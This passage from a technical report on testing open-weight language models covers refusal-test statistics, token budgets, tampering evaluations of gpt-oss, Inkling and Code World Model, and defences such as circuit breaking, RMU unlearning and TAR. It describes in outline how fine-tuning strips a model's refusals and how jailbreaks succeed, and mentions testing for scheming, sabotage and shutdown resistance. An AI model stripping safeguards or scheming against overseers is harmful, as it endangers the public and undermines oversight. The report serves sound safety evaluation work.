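Compression is therefore useful for comparing the lab's model with a reference model, provided the two aren't close. The fraction of tasks needed varies by benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results to find how many tasks were needed to reach the same verdict on two agents as the full benchmark. It took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, which covers everyday app use, and 90% in SWE-bench Verified, which covers software repairs. When the tasks kept can't separate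 two models, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, advise leaving the comparison unresolved. The lab should then run the full benchmark or stop claiming that its model is weaker.

Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent solved, which are the ones that would reveal a new danger. A lab can drop these tasks to save money on a leaderboard entry, but it should keep them in a hacking test.

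### What zero failures can show

Suppose the lab sends its model 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate needn't be zero. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*.

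If a test produces no failures in *n* trials, the lab can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Prompts, all refused | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test of 100 prompts can't show that a model's failure rate is below 3%, even if the model passes every one. That is a weak guarantee for a model that strangers can query as often as they like. At a 3% failure rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

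The rule assumes independent trials, but prompts that paraphrase one another aren't independent. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of near-duplicates and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 prompts count as about 158 and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Repeated answers to one prompt are even more alike, so a lab that samples three answers to each of 1,000 prompts can't count them as 3,000 independent trials.

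Some published results confuse the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response with the share of all responses that are harmful. According to Kaur, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. These figures give a plausible range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. They aren't enough to calculate the share of all responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

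Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time, a lab needs about 3,700 prompts for each. All these figures apply only to requests like the ones in the test, so a test using blunt English prompts can't show how often a model fails in Swahili or in a long role-play.

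I would still run the refusal test, because it is cheap and catches gross faults. But for an open-weight model, it only shows how the model behaves for people who leave the refusals in place (the next section covers tests of a model without them). Refusals can also distort the results of a knowledge test. If the marking program scores a refusal as a wrong answer, a model that refuses half the questions will get a low score even if it could have answered them correctly, so the lab should count refusals separately.

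### How small budgets understate agents

When an agent runs out of tokens partway through a task, the test records a failure, even if the agent could have finished with more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* examines how often this happens, in work done with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so there was no obvious point at which to stop raising it.

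AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. AISI estimated that one recent model could complete, 80% of the time, tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI's comparison of open and closed models, described earlier, used the 2.5-million limit for its short tasks. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so the gap it measured might be different at a higher limit.

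Tests run on a small compute budget seem to be most misleading for hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the token limits on seven benchmarks. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, while going from 16,000 to 10 million added almost nothing on a medical benchmark. Defensive security work may also gain little. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised success on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks.

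A small lab has to check whether its model stops improving as the token budget grows, because weaker models don't always level off early. The two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on mathematics did, but on short hacking tasks all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

A small lab can afford to check whether its model would score higher with more tokens. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. To save money, the lab can give every task a short attempt and then continue only the unfinished ones. If it records the token count at each success, it can also calculate the score at every lower limit without another run. It can then compare the scores at the full limit and at half the limit to see whether the model is still improving. McFadyen and colleagues divide the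 difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat anything under 1 percentage point as nearly flat. A model that solves 20% of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 23% with 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its true ability is higher than 23%.

If the lab can't afford to continue testing until the curve flattens, it should publish the token limit with the score and describe the score as a minimum. It should also test the reference model with the same limit. The comparison may still be misleading, because one model may make better use of extra tokens. A few long runs of both models on the hardest tasks would show whether the lab's model catches up.

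### Free tools, shared results and outside testers

The testing software is free. Inspect, AISI's testing framework, runs both question sets and agents, and McFadyen et al. and Zhang et al. both used it. The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is a common choice for question sets, and Stanford's HELM is another option. A lab of twenty people has no reason to write its own framework, but it may need to write some of its own questions because the model could have seen public ones in training.

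A lab can save even more by reusing other people's results. The EvalEval Coalition runs Every Eval Ever, a shared format for test results with converters for the output of Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. If someone has already tested the reference model and deposited the full records, the lab pays only for its own model's runs. This works only if the prompts, tools and token limits match, so a bare percentage in another lab's announcement is little use as a baseline.

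Testing is cheaper for a mid-capability lab than for a leading one, because richer organisations have already studied the same abilities in stronger models and the price of running models has since fallen. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough and timely testing of new AI abilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, and that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year.

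Few outside testers publish their prices. AISI reports that computing for Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for some hard ones, but not what Irregular charges for its staff's time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff worked on the computer-based novice study, and METR, which tests AI agents, have relevant expertise, but a small lab would have to ask them for a quote. Below I assume that an independent specialist charges $1,500 a day, which is a guess.

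That money may buy better evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence if a dangerous model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a real tester's success rate has to be measured. The lab can get a first idea of it by having the tester try the reference model too. If the tester can't get anything dangerous out of a model known to be capable of it, finding nothing in the lab's own model is very weak evidence of safety.

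### The invented lab's test plan

This plan spends about a third of the hypothetical lab's $100,000, because the later practices also need money. The prices exclude the salaries of the lab's own staff, which would probably cover two people for six weeks. "Three models" means the lab's own, the strongest open-weight model in the domain, and the strongest one that runs on the same hardware.

| Test | What the lab runs | Most it should cost |
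|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,000 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, three answers each, on three models | $500 |
| Willingness | 3,000 varied harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, three answers each; paid reviewers check 1,000 verdicts | $3,500 |
| Hacking as an agent | 40 tasks, five attempts each, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, on three models | $13,000 |
| Loss of control | 50 scenarios, such as an order to shut down, 20 runs each, on two models | $500 |
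| Outside biology specialist | Ten days on the lab's model and a reference model | $15,000 |
| Repeats | Everything that a late change to the model invalidates | $3,500 |
| Total | | $36,000 |

The hacking tests use at most 10 billion tokens per model (40 × 5 × 50 million). For GLM-5.2, that costs $4,600 at the price used earlier. The lab runs its own model on rented chips. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. At a cautious 10% of the H100's rated speed, the tests take about 1,700 chip-hours, or $4,200. A second reference model of similar size costs about the same. The actual cost should be lower, because a run ends when the model succeeds.

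The lab should run the knowledge tests first, while it can still change the model, because they cost almost nothing. If the model scores close to the best open-weight model in biology, the specialist should spend all ten days on biology. If it scores far below, a few days will do, and the lab can spend the rest of the money on hacking tests. Late in the project, the lab should run the full test plan on the exact version it means to publish, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

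The plan has large gaps. Its 3,000 prompts cover four domains, with 750 in each, so even if the model passed them all, its true failure rate in a domain could still be 0.4%, or more if the prompts resemble one another. The plan includes no trial with novices, so it can't measure how much the model would help them. It doesn't test long attacks on whole networks, for which AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and it tests chemistry only with questions.

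Manipulation is the most awkward gap in these tests. The refusal test can show whether the model agrees to write propaganda, but measuring whether that propaganda would persuade anyone requires human subjects. On this budget, the lab can support the claim that its model trails the best open-weight one in hacking and in knowledge of biology and chemistry. For manipulation, it would have to argue from the model's general weakness, even though testing each domain separately was meant to avoid that kind of inference.

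## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

The tests priced so far use the model as the lab would publish it, with its refusals in place. That would be the right version to test if the lab kept the weights, because every user would get it. But users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the model can't do the task.

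OpenAI saw an extreme case of this when it gave gpt-oss-120b a biology test that asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on the test. The model scored zero because it refused every question, but a copy that OpenAI had trained to answer, and to do well at biology, scored higher than the experts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise other developers for estimating the harm of a release from refusal rates, which measure only how the published version behaves.

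A tampering evaluation tests what a model can do once somebody has weakened or removed its safeguards. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the practical risks of an open-weight model. The three versions range in cost from nothing to more than a million dollars.

### What each version reveals and costs

The cheapest way to test a model without its safeguards is to switch off any filters around it and repeat the ordinary tests, as DeepSeek requires before each open-weight release. This shows what people get if they download the model and run it unchanged. A lab that has never hosted its model has no filters to switch off, so its ordinary tests already cover this case. These tests won't reveal abilities that the model's own refusals hide.

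To find dangerous abilities that the model's refusals hide, the lab can train a private copy that no longer refuses and test it. Making the copy is cheap. Casper and colleagues note that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. The lab's main expense is rerunning its tests for dangerous abilities.

In the most expensive version of this test, the lab simulates a capable attacker by training a copy of the model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, usually with extra tools and material from experts. This estimates how capable somebody could make the model at that task, which may be well beyond what it can do at release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time alone.

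### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model up to the level that the company's safety framework calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

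Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who has technical skill and money but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers could match. They first made a copy that refused almost no requests and kept its scores on harmless benchmarks. They then trained one copy for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, on 264 practice challenges. They did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, a third danger in the framework, because the model was not close to the High level there.

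They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the biology copy did as follows:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
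| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The copy also did worse than human experts at finding and fixing errors in protocols. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the copy averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528 with a browser.

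Training for hacking achieved much less. The original model never refused a hacking test, so the training had no hidden ability to uncover. On professional-level challenges, the copy trained for hacking scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. They mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably alert its owner.

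OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training had not raised the model to the High level in either domain. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The answer to the second question is less certain. According to OpenAI's model card, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the specially trained copy on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues more cautiously report that the copy was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, and that on most tests, others came close to the *original* gpt-oss without a browser. They acknowledge that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

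The comparison also depended on timing. OpenAI began with R1-0528 as its main reference model, and the biology copy generally beat it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study and did well enough to persuade OpenAI that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished before they came out, the same model would have looked like a larger advance. However, OpenAI did not give the rival models the same special training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

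OpenAI had SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang check its method. They read a draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. The review led to the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have seen online. OpenAI declined to use stronger agent software in every test because it expected little gain. A small lab couldn't copy the study, but it could afford this kind of review, which needs a few experts for a day or two each.

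### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The company released those weights on 30 July.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed both models. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, ordinary harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with innocent lookalikes in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access:

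- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines also trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. It calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but OpenAI tried to estimate a considerably worse case. Thinking Machines describes training the copies only to comply, not to get better at anything dangerous.

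The company reports that its own tests put both models in line with other open-weight ones. The outside testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. In some areas, they instead found that the safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. Those existing safeguards can be weak. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The copies of the two models that no longer refused requests gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

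Thinking Machines argued for release on the grounds that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous domains, and that defenders already had to cope with them. Removing the refusals had not revealed substantially greater ability. The company also considered whether image and audio input, or easier customisation, might make a harmful ability easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

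This is the marginal-risk argument, supported by the right kind of test, but outsiders can't check the result. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's score on StrongREJECT, a refusal test (98.6%), but no scores for the copy that no longer refuses. It also doesn't name the open-weight models the copy was comparable to. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarks that the card is much shorter than he expects from American labs. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments up to July 2026 but has no entry for Inkling, so Thinking Machines' summary is the main public account of what Apollo found.

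The published benchmarks make part of the argument plausible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A model that far behind at general computer work is unlikely to lead at hacking, but the result provides very little evidence about its abilities in biology.

Testing Inkling-Small separately was a good decision, because it is about as capable as the full Inkling at some tasks and much easier to run. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 80.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the full Inkling's 77.6%. A compressed version runs on a single high-end data-centre chip, whereas the compressed Inkling needs at least four.

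### How often developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues looked for tampering evaluations in the documentation of ten popular language model families from 2025, each its developer's most downloaded. They found only one, from OpenAI, and knew of no other frontier open-weight model with such a test reported before release. They found none for the six image and video generators they checked, although people commonly use those models to make deepfakes. They caution that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

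With Inkling and Inkling-Small, at least three models from two developers have been tested with their safeguards removed. Of the two developers, only OpenAI has published scores. Neither is a small lab. Willison reports that Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six, which counts six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about ten times as much compute as the invented lab's.

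Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and is much closer in size to the invented lab's model. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore such tests later. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the model as shipped with three other open-weight models as shipped. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, and the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

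Meta's assumption seems too optimistic. Once one expert removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, as people have done with thousands of models, nobody else needs that expertise.

Meta's results also show how refusals can distort a comparison. On some challenges, gpt-oss-120b gave general advice about how to proceed but did not carry it out. Meta thinks this may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hardest Cybench challenges, while the other three models each solved 12.5%. Underestimating gpt-oss made Meta's own model look relatively more dangerous, so it did not undermine the conclusion. If Meta's model had refused instead, it would have looked safer than it was.

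Government testing is sometimes a partial substitute. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes published their finding that the model assisted with attacks, as Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* When a model rarely refuses, testing it as shipped reveals most of what testing a copy with its refusals removed would. But a small lab can't count on a government institute to test its model.

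### What the invented lab can run

The lab should test a non-refusing copy of the model, and it can afford to. The cheapest way is to use the copy for most of the tests already planned. The lab runs all 40 hacking tasks on the copy, and only ten of them on the original to check that the extra training hasn't damaged the copy. The biology specialist works mainly with the copy, for the same fee.

| Extra item | Most it should cost |
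|---|---|
| Making the non-refusing copy, with several tries | $500 |
| Repeating the knowledge questions, a few hundred of them with a web browser | $500 |
| Ten hacking tasks on the original model | $1,050 |
| Total | $2,050 |

That raises the lab's testing bill from $36,000 to about $38,000 and takes perhaps two weeks of one employee's time. The browser is worth including because most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology copy came from ending its refusals and giving it a browser.

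The lab can't afford to simulate OpenAI's attacker, since even $1 million is ten times its safety budget and more than half its pretraining bill. It probably doesn't need to for a general-purpose mid-capability model, because an attacker with that much money would do better to start from a stronger open-weight model.

OpenAI's result may not apply to a small lab. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why further training for hacking helped so little. A small lab's model has probably had less of that training, so an attacker may have more room to improve it. A narrow gap between the copy and the reference model is therefore weak evidence. If the gap is narrow in one domain, the lab could spend $5,000, or 2,000 H100-hours, on training a copy for that domain alone, or it could wait until somebody releases a stronger model. A lab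 releasing a specialised biology or hacking model should do the extra training whatever the gap, since an attacker may have no stronger model to use instead.

The lab also needs to remove the reference model's safeguards, or the comparison will be uneven. GLM-5.2 refuses so little that the lab can probably use it as shipped. If the lab picks a reference model that does refuse and leaves its safeguards in place, the lab's own copy will look relatively more capable. That error is on the safe side, because the lab's claim is stronger if its copy still scores clearly lower.

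### False comfort and the lack of a standard

If testers fail to draw out an ability, the results look the same as if the model lacked it. Removing refusals clumsily can make a model worse at everything, and the lab might mistake the damage for safety. Comparing the modified copy with the original on harmless benchmarks will catch this. The lab should also confirm that the copy has stopped refusing. If it answers 300 varied prompts without a refusal, the rule of three puts its refusal rate on such prompts below 1%, with 95% confidence.

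Neither check shows that the lab has found the most the model can do. Even OpenAI doubted that it had reached its model's limit, because its hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, its agent tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A lab of twenty people will put in less effort, so its scores are minimum estimates of the model's ability. Casper and colleagues add that small amounts of extra training and longer reasoning have sometimes raised models well above their advertised abilities, and that nobody understands this untapped ability well in open-weight models.

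No standard procedure exists for testing a model with its safeguards removed. According to Casper and colleagues, results vary with the settings and data a tester chooses, and researchers measure the effort of an attack in different ways, including training steps, compute and tokens. They cite two recent toolkits for such tests (the next section gives results from one, TamperBench) but think neither covers the full range of threats. They also worry that without common tests, developers can pass with superficial safeguards. A developer that reports removing the refusals and finding nothing new could have spent an afternoon on the test or three months.

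The lab can make its result easier to judge by publishing how much computing and staff time it spent, how often the copy with safeguards removed still refused, and the scores of that copy, the original and the reference models. It can publish all of this without showing an attacker how to remove the safeguards. OpenAI likewise described its method only in outline.

### Keeping the copy secure

The lab also has to protect the copy without safeguards. OpenAI did not release its versions. A small lab should keep the copy on as few machines as possible, give access only to named people, and delete it after the tests. Outside testers can use it on the lab's machines, so the lab never has to send them the file. Harmful answers from the copy need the same protection.

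The damage from a leak would depend on which copy leaked and when. After the release, a leaked copy that only had its refusals removed would save an attacker little, since others could make one for tens of dollars. Before the release, a leak would make the model public without its refusals, and the lab could no longer choose whether to release it. This would be worst if the lab had just decided against release because of the test results. A copy trained for maximum ability is dangerous to lose at any time, because it would give an attacker the expensive part of the work.

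## Refusal training, tamper-resistant training and unlearning

If tests show that a model would be dangerous without its refusals, the lab can try to add protections that are harder to remove. Pretraining is over by then, so nearly all the options are forms of fine-tuning. Refusal training changes what the model answers, while circuit breaking disrupts the internal processing that leads to a harmful answer. Unlearning tries to suppress the dangerous knowledge. Tamper-resistant training tries to keep any of these protections in place when other people fine-tune the model further.

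### Refusal training

In its simplest form, refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights to make the refusals more likely. It minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln *p*(refusal | request)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the refusal, given the request. The loss falls from 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 to 0.1 when *p* is 0.9.

Many developers then train on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings supply the reward signals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar effect with less machinery. For a harmful request *x*, a refusal *y*⁺ and a compliant answer *y*⁻, its loss is:

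loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*p*(*y*⁺|*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − ln(*p*(*y*⁻|*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here *p*₀ is the probability before this round of training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability faster than the compliant answer does. The quality of the examples limits both methods. An earlier instalment of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that human feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong.

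The computing for refusal training costs almost nothing. If the example lab trains three times on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, at six operations per parameter per token, it needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or four H100-hours. Most of the money goes on the examples. Another model can draft them, but people should check a good share, because poor examples can teach the model to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. Checking 2,000 examples at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, or $5,000 at $30 an hour.

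Refusals are imperfect even if nobody changes the weights. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with thorough refusal training, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly. Across ten tests, nine of which used a trick or attack, it complied 38.1% of the time on average and 91.2% of the time in the worst test.

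Fine-tuning does more damage. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the same model through five kinds of hostile fine-tuning. Afterwards, harmful prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time on average. According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary safeguards consistently fail within dozens of steps of such training. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

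### Circuit breaking

Refusal training targets the model's words, so if a user gets the model past its refusal, nothing stops it from completing the harmful answer. Circuit breaking changes the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Zou and colleagues train the model so that when it starts to produce harmful text, its activations depart from their normal values and it usually writes gibberish.

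The training uses one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless ones. Call the original model's activations *h*₀ and the new ones *h*:

break = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)), on harmful text

keep = ‖*h* − *h*₀‖, on harmless text

loss = *a* × break + *b* × keep

The cosine is 1 if the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Minimising "break" therefore turns the activations away from those that produced the harmful answer, and the max stops training from pushing them past a right angle. "Keep" measures how far the model has drifted on harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on "break" and gradually shifts it to "keep" until *a* and *b* are equal.

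This worked very well on unmodified models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average compliance over the ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and a Mistral model's fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. The main side effect was that the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests in a sample of real conversations, up from 2.2%. The protection was strongest for the kinds of harm in the training examples, so a lab needs examples from every domain it worries about.

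Circuit breaking showed no sign of making the model more resistant to fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken copy of the Llama model, harmful prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the version with plain refusal training. They tested only five kinds of attack, so the difference may not mean much.

Circuit breaking could still be worth having, because many people use open-weight models through somebody else's product. When a firm runs the model on its own servers, its customers can type whatever they like but can't change the weights, so the firm benefits from a tenfold drop in harmful answers. Casper and colleagues also mention that a model with no knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them if somebody includes a relevant paper in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this until the model was fine-tuned.

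Zou and colleagues trained only a small set of add-on weights and published their code. One run on the hypothetical lab's model should take a few chip-hours, so $500 would pay for dozens of runs.

### Unlearning with RMU

To find out whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, researchers need questions that test for it but are safe to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent over $200,000 having experts write such questions for *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are proxies because they cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as a precursor or one component. The version in common use has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on hacking and 408 on chemistry, by the count in *ICCU* (2026). Each has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

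There is some evidence that the proxy works. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. The hacking questions are weaker. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of the 128 questions checked did not test dangerous knowledge, including one that asked which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had forgotten only the dangerous material would therefore score somewhat above 25%.

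*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that a low WMDP score after unlearning doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the right things, because a model with general damage will also score low. Anyone who reports a WMDP score after unlearning should also report a general knowledge score, usually from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the standard method and the one that newer methods try to beat. It also works on activations:

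forget = ‖*h* − *c* × *u*‖², on dangerous text

keep = ‖*h* − *h*₀‖², on harmless text

loss = forget + *α* × keep

Here *u* is a random direction, *c* is a large number that sets how far to push, and *α* sets how much weight to give to leaving everything else unchanged. After training, passages on the targeted topics, such as virus engineering, all produce activations that point in the same meaningless direction. Li and colleagues first published a version called CUT, which pushed activations away from an expert's and towards a novice's. Later papers, such as *Exploration Hacking* (2026), treat CUT and RMU as one method.

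Li and colleagues tried unlearning on Yi-34B, a model close in size to the invented lab's. Its biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and its hacking score from 45.8% to 29.2%, while its average MMLU score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Some of the damage was concentrated in particular subjects. In a smaller model, scores for introductory virology and computer security fell heavily, so nurses, biology students and network administrators would notice the loss most. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

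Unlearning seemed to remove the knowledge. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps. On the unlearned version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, or seven hours of computing. The search covered only one question from biology and one from hacking, so this is thin evidence. A separate test looked for the right answers directly in the unlearned model's activations and did little better than chance.

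But Li and colleagues also stated that the method doesn't stop people from retraining an open model. Bengio and colleagues cite later research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biology score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but hostile fine-tuning raised it back to 64.9%, averaged over 26 variants of the attack.

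Those numbers allow a rough calculation of durability, the share of the effect that remains:

durability = (70.5 − 64.9) ÷ (70.5 − 31.2) = 14%

RMU is at least cheap, because it updates only three layers of the model and Li and colleagues published the texts it needs. The invented lab could run it many times for $500.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to raise that 14%. The idea is to attack the model repeatedly during training and to adjust it until the attacks stop working:

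1. Start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning or refusals.
2. Make a temporary copy and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has recovered.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, without changing how the model handles harmless text.
5. Throw the copy away and start again from step 2.

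For dangerous knowledge, they went round this loop 750 times. The training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise:

*a* × E[*R*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* × *K*(*θ*)

attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over different attacks. *R* is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and *K* is low if the original model still predicts harmless text well and has similar activations to before. Tamirisa and colleagues set *b* to 1 and *a* to 3 or 4, so resistance counts for more than usefulness. Tracing exactly how each original weight affects the copy after 64 steps would take too much computing, so they treat the adjustment that would make the copy safer as a good enough adjustment for the original.

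The choice of *R* made a large difference. Rewarding the attacked copy for uncertainty, so that it spreads its probability evenly over possible next words, eventually produced a defence that held through all 64 steps. The more obvious choice, making the attacker's own loss as high as possible, worked less well because the model learned to block only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered.

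The table gives the WMDP scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with durability calculated as above. The "after" scores are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No protection | RMU, before → after | RMU's durability | TAR, before → after | TAR's durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 14% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 83% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 9% | 28.4% → 27.1% | All of it |
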